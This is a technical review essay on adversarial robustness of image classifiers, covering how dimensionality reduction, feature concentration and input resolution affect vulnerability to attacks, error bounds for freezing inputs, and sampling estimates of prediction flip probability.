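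Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity also helps against ℓ2 attacks, but their general bound does not support this. The bound depends on the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, which is exactly 1 for ordinary PCA and at least 1 for sparse PCA, whose sums also have length 1 but need not be perpendicular. In the example, both sums have an ℓ2 norm of 1, so they resist ℓ2 changes equally well, but an attacker who can change a single pixel has five times as much influence on the sparse sum. The margin may also shrink, because the sparse sums preserve less of the variation.

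In experiments on MNIST and on photographs of aeroplanes and frogs, small neural networks lost accuracy more slowly under attack with sparse PCA than with ordinary PCA. The attacks had ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budgets, so the experiments don't show how well sparse PCA works against an attacker who can change a few pixels a lot.

Feature selection gives less consistent results. In *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Meymani and Razavi-Far applied four reduction methods to five kinds of classifier, using malware samples with more than 260 features. They scored each method by how much it reduced the accuracy lost to an attack. Two methods that keep the features most informative about the label usually helped. PCA and recursive elimination, which repeatedly drops the feature a trained model ranks lowest, often did harm when the attacker shifted the test data. PCA made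 nearest-neighbour classifiers much worse.

That attack adds the same number to every feature of every sample, which is far weaker than a worst-case change for each sample. It may also affect PCA unusually strongly. If a component gives 260 features equal positive weights and has length 1, a shift of 0.5 in each feature moves the component by about 8, whereas feature selection leaves each remaining feature shifted by 0.5. The other attacks corrupted the training data, which is a separate problem. The score can also be positive when reduction makes a classifier less accurate both with and without an attack. For example, accuracy might fall under attack from 90% to 60% before reduction and from 50% to 40% after it.

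A defender can also reduce the number of inputs by shrinking the images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on three datasets of photographs and generated images, at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. They measured the mean squared change per input that was enough to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, this change fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 as the resolution rose.

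The trend depends on dividing by the number of inputs. On the food photographs, the typical change per input fell from 0.018 to 0.0075, but the number of inputs rose from 12,288 to 480,000, so the Euclidean length of the whole change rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. The length also rose on the other two datasets. Large images are therefore easier to attack if the limit is on the average change per pixel, which is closer to what a viewer might notice, and harder if it is on the total length. Using small images also lowers accuracy on unaltered data. Shrinking an image averages many pixels rather than selecting a few, so we can infer little from it about a model that relies on a few pixels in a large image.

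JPEG compression is a related defence, since it discards fine detail that an attack may use. On the food photographs at 64 × 64, JPEG compression raised the mean squared change needed to fool a ResNet-50 by about 40%, whereas adversarial training raised it 23-fold. At 400 × 400, compression lowered the change needed. Compression can remove a change that an attacker has already made, but it does not protect in this way against one made afterwards. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reports that attacks on the compressed form of an image shift a network's output more than attacks on its pixels with the same nominal budget.

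### Can discarding information cause fragility?

One theoretical argument is that reduction itself causes adversarial examples. *Trust but Verify* (2019) hypothesizes that classifiers are unavoidably fragile because they compress their inputs into a few quantities before deciding. An attacker then has to change only those quantities, even if the input as a whole still looks like its original class. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) use matrix theory to show that a network's robustness can be as low as $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the best any classifier can achieve on $d$-dimensional inputs. They report that experiments, including some on ImageNet, match the theory well.

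A simple example shows how such a factor can arise. Suppose the centres of two classes differ by 1 in each of 100 inputs. The Euclidean distance between them is 10, so a classifier that weighs all the inputs equally withstands a change of length 5 at either centre. A classifier that uses only one input withstands a change of 0.5, which is $1/\sqrt{100}$ as much. If the attack is measured in the ℓ∞ norm instead, the two classifiers are equally robust, since each withstands a change of 0.5 to every input. If the attacker can change each input by up to 1 but wants to change as few as possible, reaching the boundary takes 50 inputs for the classifier that uses them all and one for the classifier that uses a single input.

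Here the inputs that the model drops are as informative as the one it keeps, so ignoring them makes the model no safer under an ℓ∞ budget and much less safe under an ℓ2 or ℓ0 budget. In the example of one strong and 100 weak features, dropping inputs made the model much safer under an ℓ∞ budget because the dropped features were so weak that a small change could reverse them.

The argument also does not imply that using fewer pixels makes robust networks more fragile than standard ones. Compression here means reducing the input to a few quantities, and a single quantity can combine every pixel. A standard network may therefore compress its input severely while spreading its gradient over many pixels. A linear classifier with equal weights does both, and it is far more vulnerable to a chosen change than to a random one. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015)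 found that for linear classifiers this gap grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, because a random change has only a small component in the direction that affects the output.

Similar trade-offs can arise among internal features. According to *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, networks that can be compressed by removing whole neurons, or by keeping only the strongest directions of their weight matrices, can develop a few highly sensitive internal directions. An attacker can exploit these directions with small changes spread over many pixels, so a network can be vulnerable internally even if no single pixel matters much.

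## Can a robust network be studied locally with only a few of its inputs?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a few input variables are enough to describe a robust network near a given example. Feature concentration makes this more plausible for a robust network than for a standard one, but for a large photograph "a few" would probably still mean thousands.

The closest proposal is in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022), which discusses randomly altering an input to measure how often a classifier's prediction changes. This brute-force approach fails when there are many features. As one remedy, the paper suggests first reducing their number, for example with PCA, since a few variables can describe many correlated features. But PCA uses only the data, and a network can be very sensitive to directions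 in which photographs hardly vary. Checking whether a reduction is safe for a particular network therefore requires examining how that network responds.

### The error from freezing the other inputs

Let x be the original input, f the network's score for its answer minus its score for one rival class, and S the set of k features to keep. Let δ be a change to the input with no entry larger than ε. The reduced description uses only $\delta_S$, which is δ with every entry outside S set to zero, so the other features stay at their original values.

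To find the error, release the frozen features gradually, along a straight line from $x + \delta_S$ to $x + \delta$. Adding up the slope of the score along the line gives

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x+\delta_S) = \int_0^1 \sum_{i \notin S} \delta_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x + \delta_S + t(\delta - \delta_S)\big) \, dt .$$

Every point on the line lies in the ℓ∞ ball, the set of all inputs within ε of x, and no $|\delta_i|$ exceeds ε. Therefore

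$$\big| f(x+\delta) - f(x+\delta_S) \big| \;\le\; \epsilon \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i \notin S} \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(z) \right| .$$

The error is at most the budget times the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient outside S anywhere in the ball. If the reduced description gives a score above this bound, the full network also ranks its original answer above the rival.

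Adversarial training can lower the bound without any concentration. On ImageNet-100, the summed absolute gradient of the robust network that Chen and colleagues trained was 1.94% of the standard network's. If the inputs that hold 90% of the standard network's gradient are kept and the rest are frozen, the frozen inputs hold the other 10%, about five times the robust network's total. Judged by these gradients alone, freezing every input of the robust network would cause a smaller error than freezing only those inputs of the standard network.

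This only shows that the robust network's score hardly moves. A more useful measure compares the error with the amount the score can move within the ball:

$$R(S) = \frac{\max_\delta \, | f(x+\delta) - f(x+\delta_S) |}{\max_\delta \, | f(x+\delta) - f(x) |} .$$

If f is linear within the ball, R(S) equals the share of the absolute gradient outside S, so keeping the features counted in k90 leaves a relative error of at most 10%. R(S) falls when the gradient becomes more concentrated on the features in S, but doesn't change when the whole gradient shrinks uniformly.

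### Why concentration at the original input is not enough

The bound depends on the gradient throughout the ball, but an input-gradient map shows the gradient at only one point. The ten-input dataset of Shah and colleagues, where a single nonzero input gives the label, illustrates the difference. Suppose a robust network sets each of the five possible signal inputs to zero if its magnitude is below 0.35, shrinks its magnitude by 0.35 otherwise, and adds up the results. An example with a signal of +1 then gets a score of 0.65. Its gradient is nonzero only at the signal, so it is as concentrated as possible.

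With a budget of 0.35, the signal alone describes the network exactly, because the other four inputs cannot pass the threshold. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can lower the signal's contribution to 0.15 and make each of the other four contribute −0.15. The network's score is then −0.45, but the signal alone still gives +0.15 and the original label. The gradient at the original input is the same in both cases.

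The important features can also differ between points in the ball, just as they can between images. If 100 points each have ten important features and share none of them, S has to contain 1,000 features.

Local linearity would rule out both problems. If the gradient outside S changes by at most η in the ℓ1 norm between x and any other point in the ball, the error is at most

$$\epsilon \left( \sum_{i \notin S} \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) \right| + \eta \right).$$

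When η is small, the gradient at the original input is enough to choose S and estimate the error. However, the reduction does not require linearity, because the score can curve sharply along the features in S as long as the other features remain unimportant.

Stable feature rankings help in a different way, by keeping the same set S suitable throughout the ball. Features within S can change order, but no feature outside S should become important. Even a perfectly stable ranking does not guarantee a small error. Suppose one feature in S has a slope of 1, and 1,000 frozen features each have a slope of 0.0001 at x but 0.01 elsewhere in the ball. The feature in S is the most important everywhere, but the combined slope of the frozen features rises from 0.1 to 10.

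Mehrpanah and colleagues found that attributions keep their direction better after adversarial training. This is encouraging, but the overall direction of an attribution vector gives little information about the combined effect of thousands of small entries.

These entries can add up to more in larger images. A gradient with d entries of size 1/√d, for example, has an ℓ1 norm of √d, so quadrupling d doubles the norm even though each entry is halved. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, before training, the vulnerability of common networks to small changes grows as the square root of the number of inputs. In its experiments, vulnerability still depended on the number of inputs after usual or robust training, though less so with stronger regularisation. Freezing every feature whose slope is below a fixed threshold is therefore risky,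 because the error depends on the sum of the slopes.

### How many inputs would a photograph need?

The robust ImageNet-100 network has a Gini index of 0.936 for integrated gradients, the same as if 6.4% of the features shared all the attribution equally and the rest had none. In the usual 224 × 224 colour image, 6.4% is about 3,200 of the 50,176 pixels, or about 9,600 of the 150,528 inputs if each colour channel is counted separately.

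Chen and colleagues probably counted pixels rather than individual colour values, because they describe an attribution map as two-dimensional, which suggests one value per pixel. They do not say how they merged the colours or how large the images were. The distinction makes little difference for a local study, because each pixel has three colour values, so letting 3,200 pixels vary means letting 9,600 inputs vary.

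The input gradient is also a better measure for this purpose than integrated gradients, because the error bound uses the input gradient and most of the path from a black image to the photograph lies outside the ball. The input gradient has an index of 0.933 for the same network. The table converts Chen and colleagues' input-gradient indices into the number of equally important inputs that would produce them, assuming the usual image sizes and counting all three colour values of each pixel.

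| Dataset | All inputs | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1,440 | 810 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 1,440 | 1,030 |
| TinyImageNet | 12,288 | 6,130 | 5,190 |
| ImageNet-100 | 150,528 | 68,600 | 10,100 |

The robust ImageNet-100 network is by far the most concentrated of the four robust networks, yet it has the most inputs left, at 10,100. Nobody can plot a function of that many variables or search it exhaustively, but the reduction would help with some calculations. For example, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how pairs of inputs interact, would take about 0.4 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, compared with about 90 gigabytes for all 150,528 inputs.

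These counts assume equal sharing, so the real k90 could be very different. If one input has 80% of the total and 32% of the inputs share the rest equally, the Gini index is still 0.936, but k90 is 16% of the inputs, or about 24,000. That is the largest k90 possible at this index. If one input has 90% of the total and 64% of the inputs share the rest equally, the index is again 0.936, but k90 is 1. Finding where a network lies between these extremes requires the full list of gradient entries.

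The important pixels probably do not lie in one compact region either. When Chen and colleagues summed the integrated gradients over blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, the robust network's index was only 0.382, compared with 0.285 for the standard network. A 224 × 224 image has 196 such blocks, and the index would be 0.382 if about 121 of them had equal shares and the rest had none. Cropping the photograph would therefore discard many important pixels, and a better set S would contain selected pixels from many parts of the image.

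### Inputs or directions?

Choosing directions instead of individual inputs can reduce the number of variables much further. If f is linear throughout the ball, the direction of the gradient is enough to describe it exactly, no matter how many inputs that direction involves.

The method of active subspaces finds suitable directions when the function is not linear. Romor, Tezzele and Rozza (2022), in *A local approach to parameter space reduction for regression and classification tasks*, describe the standard version, which starts from the matrix

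$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[ \nabla f \, \nabla f^{\top} \big].$$

The average is over a chosen distribution of inputs, such as the uniform distribution over the ball. Each eigenvalue $\lambda_j = \mathbb{E}[(v_j \cdot \nabla f)^2]$ of M is the average squared slope of f along its eigenvector $v_j$. If an eigenvalue is zero, f does not change along that eigenvector anywhere in the ball. The active subspace is spanned by the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

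Suppose the gradient is (2, 2) at half of the points and (1, −1) at the other half. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has an eigenvalue of 4 in the direction (1, 1) and 1 in the direction (1, −1). Keeping the direction (1, 1) accounts for 80% of the total squared slope. The diagonal entries of M are the average squared slopes of the individual inputs, so keeping either input accounts for only 50%. By this measure, the best r directions are always at least as good as the best r inputs.

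Under certain conditions on the distribution, the eigenvalues also limit the error. If h is the best approximation to f that uses only the r kept directions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - h)^2\big] \;\le\; c \sum_{j > r} \lambda_j ,$$

where c depends on the distribution. This is an average over random inputs, and an attacker can do far more harm than the average suggests. If 140,000 frozen inputs have the same small slope, the worst change within an ℓ∞ budget shifts a linear score about 650 times as much as a typical random change within the same budget. Directions that are adequate for studying random noise may therefore be inadequate for studying attacks.

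Freezing inputs also ensures that the reduced change always stays within the ℓ∞ budget. Projecting a change onto a direction can push it over the budget. For example, if the budget is 1, the change (1, 1) is allowed, but projecting it onto the direction (0.8, 0.6) gives (1.12, 0.84), whose first entry is too large.

The best directions can differ from one part of the input space to another, so Romor and colleagues use a local version of the method, which divides the inputs into clusters and computes a separate matrix for each. Splitting a cluster never raises the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, so each part may need fewer directions. They tested the method on scientific and engineering models, including ones of the spread of Ebola and the shape of an aerofoil. In a study of inputs near one photograph, the cluster would be the ball around it.

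Unlike the sum of eigenvalues, the actual error does not always fall. Romor and colleagues give a counterexample with two inputs. The function rises steadily with the first input except in a narrow strip, where it also oscillates very rapidly by tiny amounts along the second. Within the strip, the function is steepest along the second input, so the local method keeps that input and averages over the first, which cancels the oscillations completely. Keeping the first input, as the method does for the whole region, gives an error that is no larger. Standard networks may have a similar problem if small, erratic gradients dominate the matrix. Less noisy gradients in a robust network would make the method more reliable, but this too needs testing.

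Sampling takes one gradient computation per point. A matrix estimated from m gradients has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, so with 50 gradients, 50 directions will always seem to be enough. To check whether they are, one can compute new gradients and measure how much of their squared length lies in the kept directions. Memory is not a serious obstacle, because one can find the directions from the gradients without building the full matrix. For an ImageNet photograph, 500 gradients take about 0.3 gigabytes.

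A network whose predictions depend on only a few directions is not necessarily robust. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues point out that these directions can be robust or nonrobust. They recommend robust training of the last layer to select the robust ones, if there are any.

### Evidence from directions and frequencies

Several experiments have examined which directions matter to a network, but none measured R(S) for a robust network. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) ranked directions in image space by the curvature of the network's output, projected images onto different subsets of them and measured accuracy. The networks had learned their sensitivity along these directions from the training data, and it largely generalised to test images. A direction that an attacker can exploit may therefore still be needed for accuracy.

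*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) measures a network's margin, which is the Euclidean length of the shortest change within a given set of directions that alters the network's answer. If the margin is large, even large changes in those directions can leave the answer the same, which makes the directions better candidates for freezing.

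They first trained a network on artificial 100-dimensional data, where one direction determined the class and the other 99 contained only noise. The median margin was 2.5 in the informative direction and 12.4 in the other 99 directions combined. It was 27.9 for three random directions and 102 for three random directions perpendicular to the informative one. A random direction usually overlaps slightly with the informative one, so measurements in random directions can hide which directions matter.

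For photographs, they used patterns of different spatial frequencies, from gradual changes across the image to fine detail. A standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies, and adversarial training increased the high-frequency margins most. This suggests that fine detail is safer to freeze in the robust network. On CIFAR-10, a standard network's margins were much more even across frequencies.

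Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also filtered the CIFAR-10 training images to keep only the lowest quarter of the frequency patterns. A network trained on the filtered images became insensitive to the missing frequencies, and its accuracy on the original test images fell by only about three percentage points. A network trained on the original images classified only 27.45% of the filtered ones correctly. A quarter of the dimensions may be enough for the task but far too few to describe a network that has learned to use the rest.

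Margins cannot replace a direct test, because they measure the effect of changing one set of directions while the others stay fixed. The frozen directions might matter only once the kept ones have moved. A margin also measures how far the input can move before the answer changes, but not how much the score varies before that point.

*Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data* (de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues, 2020) explains ImageNet classifiers with only 25 variables, each a group of the 224 × 224 frequency patterns in an image. It calculates a Shapley value for each group, which is the average change in the network's predicted probability when that group is added to those already present, averaged over every order of adding the groups. The groups not yet added are taken from other images.

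The networks were a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, both for a restricted version of ImageNet. The robust network relied mainly on low frequencies, both in a single photograph and across the dataset, while the standard one was also sensitive to higher frequencies. Low-frequency patterns are relatively few; those with up to 0.1 cycles per pixel, for example, make up about 3% of the total, or roughly 1,600 for each colour.

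These results do not establish that 25 variables can describe a network near one input. Replacing a whole group with its counterpart from another photograph is a much larger change than an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 normally allows. All the patterns in a group also change together, so the Shapley values do not show whether patterns within it differ in their effects.

Dependence on low frequencies is hard to reconcile with dependence on a few scattered pixels, because a smooth gradient has similar values at neighbouring pixels, whereas a gradient confined to a single pixel contains all frequencies equally. Yet on ImageNet-100, much of the robust network's extra concentration came from differences between single pixels and their neighbours.

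Part of the explanation may be that gradients measure the response to changes of equal size, while Shapley values also depend on how much photographs differ at each frequency. Natural photographs differ most at low frequencies, so low frequencies can have large Shapley values even if the network's gradient is no larger there. This cannot explain everything, because margins are also based on the length of a change, and they too suggest that robust networks are less sensitive to fine detail. Measuring pixels and frequencies on the same network would show which gives the smaller error for a given number of variables.

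**Projection inside the network.** Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, discard directions among a network's internal features. They take the activity in the penultimate layer and find the eigenvectors $u_i$ of its covariance matrix, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. If $\beta_c$ contains the last layer's weights for class c, each direction gets the score

$$s_c(u_i) = \lambda_i \, (\beta_c \cdot u_i)^2 .$$

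A direction scores highly if activity varies a lot along it and the class score depends on it. For example, a variance of 4 and a weight of 1 give a score of 4, while a variance of 0.1 and a weight of 3 give only 0.9. The method keeps the K highest-scoring directions for each class and removes the others from the last layer's weights, so running the network takes no more computation than before. Singh and colleagues report that this consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, including for networks that were already robust.

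The results suggest that a robust network can do without some of its internal directions. But computing the penultimate layer still requires every input, and the method uses the same directions for the whole dataset, so the results don't show how many inputs matter near one photograph. Neither do the estimates of Salvatore and colleagues, which concern all the images a network assigns to a class.

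### A direct test for one model

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) splits the principal components of a dataset into robust and nonrobust ones, then confines an attack to each set in turn. The same split could form part of a feasibility test, because it would show how much harm an attacker can do through the kept or the frozen features alone. In that work, however, the cutoff was chosen by hand to make the nonrobust components explain most of the harm, whereas a feasibility test has to choose S before measuring the error.

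*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) allows changes in only r directions and builds a simpler substitute for a network that labels every pixel. It then uses conformal inference to bound the substitute's error relative to the network, measuring that error on samples not used to build the substitute. With 999 such samples, for example, the 990th smallest error is at least as large as the error on a new sample with at least 99% probability, provided all the samples come from the same distribution. But the method assumes that nothing changes outside the r directions, so a feasibility test has to examine that assumption.

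For a given model, such a test could have five steps:

1. Choose the test inputs, the budget ε and the largest k that the planned study can handle. Set the largest acceptable error in units of the score, for instance a tenth of the largest change in score that an attack can produce within the ball.
2. At each input, compute gradients at many points in the ball, including points found by attacks, and let S be the k features with the largest average absolute gradients.
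3. Use projected gradient descent from many starting points to find the change δ that makes $|f(x+\delta) - f(x+\delta_S)|$ as large as possible. The search must be free to move the kept and frozen features together.
4. Repeat the search with different values of k and ε, with random sets of k features, and with k active or low-frequency directions in place of inputs.
5. Run the same test on a standard network and on a robust network that gradient distillation has made less concentrated.

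A single change that produces an error above the limit proves that S is inadequate at that input. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that S is adequate, because the search can miss the worst case. For a small network, formal verification may be able to bound the gradient outside S throughout the ball, in which case the error bound guarantees that the reduction is safe. For a large network, conformal inference can support a claim about random changes but not about attacks.

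Comparing the ordinary robust network with the distilled one would show whether concentration is responsible for a successful reduction. If the ordinary network needs 500 inputs and the distilled one needs 5,000 for the same relative error, concentration probably explains the difference. If both need about 500, the Gini index is a poor guide to whether a network is suitable for local study.

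## Would local reduction improve uncertainty estimates?

A local description would be useful for estimating how likely a prediction is to change when its inputs vary as they do in real use. A thermometer may be off by half a degree, for example, or a camera may add some noise. If c(x) is the class a model predicts for input x, and δ is a random change drawn from the distribution of such errors, the flip probability is

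$$P(x) = \Pr\big[\, c(x + \delta) \neq c(x) \,\big].$$

The probability that random input errors flip a model's answer differs from both its worst-case robustness and its confidence. Suppose a logistic regression has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01, and answers "yes" when the score is positive. One example gets a score of 4. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 in every input give the score a standard deviation of 1, so they flip the answer about 3 times in 100,000. An attacker can flip it by moving every input by just over 0.04. The model's confidence is 98.2%. Doubling all the weights raises the confidence to 99.97% but doesn't change the flip probability or the smallest successful attack.

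A low flip probability does not mean that the prediction is correct. A model that always answers "yes" has a flip probability of zero.

### Sampling around one prediction

In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler estimate the flip probability by brute-force sampling. They write a function that generates realistic errors for a given input, draw many samples from it, run the classifier on each altered input and count how often the answer changes. The method needs no access to the classifier's internals. The denominator in their formula for the exact probability looks like a mistake, because the sampling procedure estimates only the numerator.

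Describing the errors is the hard part, and it takes expert knowledge. For continuous features, Scher and Trügler suggest a multivariate normal distribution, whose covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a categorical feature, a table can give the probability that one value turns into another. The distribution can differ between inputs. For example, a sensor may be less accurate at high temperatures.

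They argue that the distance to the nearest adversarial example is no substitute. One of their examples is a rule that answers "yes" only if two inputs both exceed their thresholds. Suppose each input has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and compare a point that is 1 above the first threshold and far above the second with a point that is 1 above both. The nearest adversarial example is at distance 1 from each point, but the errors flip the rule's answer 16% of the time at the first point and 29% of the time at the second.

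Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on the Iris flower data, on 32 features of radar signals from the Ionosphere dataset, and on a neural network that predicts fog at Graz airport from ten weather variables. The measures gave different results on all three, and they ranked some predictions differently on the Iris and Ionosphere data. For the fog network, Scher and Trügler took the errors from ten alternative reconstructions of the weather at each hour. Most predictions hardly ever changed, and none had a flip probability above 50%.

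### Does sampling fail with many inputs?

Estimating a probability does not require exploring the whole region around an input. Scher and Trügler, however, say that brute-force sampling is "bound to fail" in high dimensions because exploring that whole region would take too many samples. They suggest reducing the number of dimensions before sampling.

Each sample either flips the answer or does not. With N independent samples and a true flip probability P, the standard error of the estimate, relative to P, is

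$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - P}{P N}} .$$

A relative error of 10% requires about N = 100(1 − P)/P samples, whether the model has three inputs or 150,000. The times in the table assume 0.65 milliseconds per sample, the reference speed that *SCARCE* (2026), a study of rare failures, uses for an MNIST digit classifier on an ordinary processor.

| Flip probability | Samples for a 10% relative error | Time |
|---|---|---|
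| 0.1 | 900 | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 6 seconds |
| 0.001 | 99,900 | 65 seconds |
| 0.000001 | 100 million | 18 hours |

A larger network takes longer per sample, but the number of samples stays the same. *SCARCE* uses plain sampling, with a million altered copies of each 784-pixel image, as the ground truth for other methods. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses the same principle to build a classifier, which runs many noisy copies of an input through a network and returns the most common class, or abstains if the vote is too close. A statistical test limits the chance of returning a class other than the one that would be most common among infinitely many copies.

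Other work also distinguishes the effect of dimension on sampling from the effect of rarity. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) notes that the sampling error does not depend on dimension, although neural networks need many samples in practice. *RoMA* (2021) describes direct sampling as infeasible because harmful inputs are extremely rare.

Scher and Trügler used 10,000 samples per prediction, which gives a relative error of about 32% at a flip probability of 0.001. If no sample flips the answer, the 95% upper limit on the flip probability is about 0.0003. They repeated each experiment 20 times and found correlations above 0.999 between runs. The estimates therefore agree well across a whole test set, but the smallest probabilities may still be inaccurate.

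### Where the number of inputs matters

A covariance matrix describing the errors in ten features has 55 distinct entries, while one for the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet photograph has about 11 billion. Even the fog study had little data for estimating the smaller matrix. Its ten reconstructions can vary around their average in at most nine directions, so a covariance matrix estimated from them alone has zero variance in at least one direction of the ten-variable input.

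A reduced feature set would help most with describing the errors in the data. If a model depends on ten of a table's 200 columns, an expert has to describe the errors in those ten carefully, but only has to show that errors in the rest are too small to matter. PCA is less suitable if the errors include white noise, which Scher and Trügler point out is not represented by the leading components.

Proving that no realistic error can change the answer requires either checking every possible combination or finding a mathematical argument that covers them all. Fewer features would make this worst-case proof much easier, but estimating the probability that an error changes the answer doesn't require it.

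Plain sampling is inefficient when failures are rare, because most samples don't produce one. Importance sampling draws errors from around a likely failure, then weights each one to correct for the change of distribution. In the example with 10,000 inputs, plain sampling needs about 3.2 million samples to estimate the failure probability with a 10% relative error. Centring the errors on the nearest failure reduces this to about 450.

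That saving comes from knowing one direction in the input space, the gradient. Keeping only a few inputs would not work, because all 10,000 matter equally. An active subspace could supply such directions for a nonlinear network. Scher and Trügler make the related suggestion of comparing the gradient with the direction in which errors are most likely.

*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) applied importance sampling to an MNIST classifier with noise on all 784 pixels. It centred the samples on 1, 20 or 40 of the most likely failure points and obtained extremely narrow confidence intervals. But a narrow interval can be wrong if the search missed a group of failures, because the samples may never reach them. Reducing the feature set makes the search easier, but it can no longer find failures that involve the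 frozen features.

Freezing inputs also doesn't reduce the computation per sample, because the network still has to process the whole image. Saving time requires replacing the network with a simple model fitted to the few features that vary.

### What frozen features can hide

A feature with a small gradient can still cause most of the changes in a model's answer if its value sometimes changes a lot. Suppose a model's score is 2 and normally distributed errors in the important features change it by a standard deviation of 0.5. These errors flip the answer 3 times in 100,000. Another feature has a weight of only 0.01, but one reading in 1,000 is missing and the software records it as −999. That lowers the score by about 10 and flips the answer. The true flip probability is about 0.001, more than thirty times the estimate from the important features.

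Many small effects can also add up. For example, 1,000 features of weight 0.002 could replace that column, each with an error whose standard deviation is 1. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel and shift the score by about 0.06, so freezing these features does little harm. If the errors all move together, as pixels do when a photograph gets brighter, they shift the score by about 2 and raise the flip probability to 17%, so the same reduction is useless.

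The reduction error discussed earlier limits how wrong the estimate can be. Let $m_S$ be the gap between the score of the original class and the highest rival score when only the features in S vary. If freezing the other features changes this gap by at most r for all but a fraction q of the errors, then

$$| P - P_S | \;\le\; q + \Pr\big( |m_S| \le r \big),$$

where $P_S$ is the flip probability with the other features frozen. The full and reduced descriptions can disagree only if the error is one of the exceptions or if the reduced gap is within r of zero. In the example with missing readings, q is 0.001, which is already far larger than the estimated flip probability.

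A safer approach uses the reduced description for most of the calculation and the full network to correct it. Suppose the true flip probability is 0.001, a fast substitute gives $P_S$ almost exactly, and the substitute and the full network disagree on 4 of every 10,000 sampled errors. Estimating the disagreement then takes about 40,000 runs of the full network, compared with 100,000 for plain sampling at the same accuracy. The saving is modest, but the correction includes the effects of the frozen features.

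Even a perfect estimate of the flip probability can give false reassurance when a model ignores a feature. Suppose a fog model doesn't use humidity, and a change in climate makes humid mornings more common. The extra humidity doesn't change the model's predictions, so it doesn't raise the flip probability, but it may make those predictions less accurate. A model that used humidity might have made less confident predictions, which could have alerted its users. Monitoring the discarded columns separately would reduce this risk.

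### How robust networks express uncertainty

Robust networks tend to be less confident than standard ones. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) compared the logits (class scores before conversion to probabilities) of standard and robust ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The robust networks had lower maximum logits and smaller gaps between the two highest. A small gap does not by itself imply a high flip probability, because a robust network's scores also move less when the input changes.

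The robust networks were also most confident about different images than the standard networks were, tending towards objects on plain backgrounds. When Seguin and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 images in each class by confidence, 11.8% had very different ranks in standard and robust networks, compared with about 1.1% between two robust networks. Adversarial training therefore changes how images rank by confidence as well as lowering confidence overall.

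Lower confidence can improve calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) compared 71 robust models with their standard counterparts and found that the robust ones were less overconfident and better calibrated when the images differed slightly from the training data. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that ordinary classifiers tend to be poorly calibrated on the inputs that are easiest to attack, although on ImageNet they were relatively well calibrated on these inputs.

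Adversarial training can also make a network underconfident. *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of such models. On unaltered images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and 7 of the 8 ImageNet models were underconfident on average. One CIFAR-10 model's average confidence was 39 percentage points too low.

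They also proved a result about two classes that explains this tendency. If the true probability of one class is z and an attacker can shift the model's probability by β, the best robust prediction is

$$\alpha = z - \beta (2z - 1).$$

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the robust model should output 0.74. The proof treats β as fixed, although training changes how far an attacker can shift the probability.

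In their main experiment, Ledda and colleagues measured how far an attacker can move a network's uncertainty, using the entropy of the class probabilities as the measure. For each image, one attack lowered the entropy as much as possible and another raised it. On CIFAR-10, excluding one model on which the attacks were unreliable, the average difference between the two results ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, out of a maximum of 2.30. On ImageNet, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, out of a maximum of 6.91.

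None of these 23 models is a standard network, so the ranges do not show how much adversarial training helped. Ledda and colleagues compared a robust and a standard network on labelling every pixel in a photograph, and the average difference was 0.25 for the robust network and 2.64 for the standard one. But the two networks had different designs, which may explain part of that gap.

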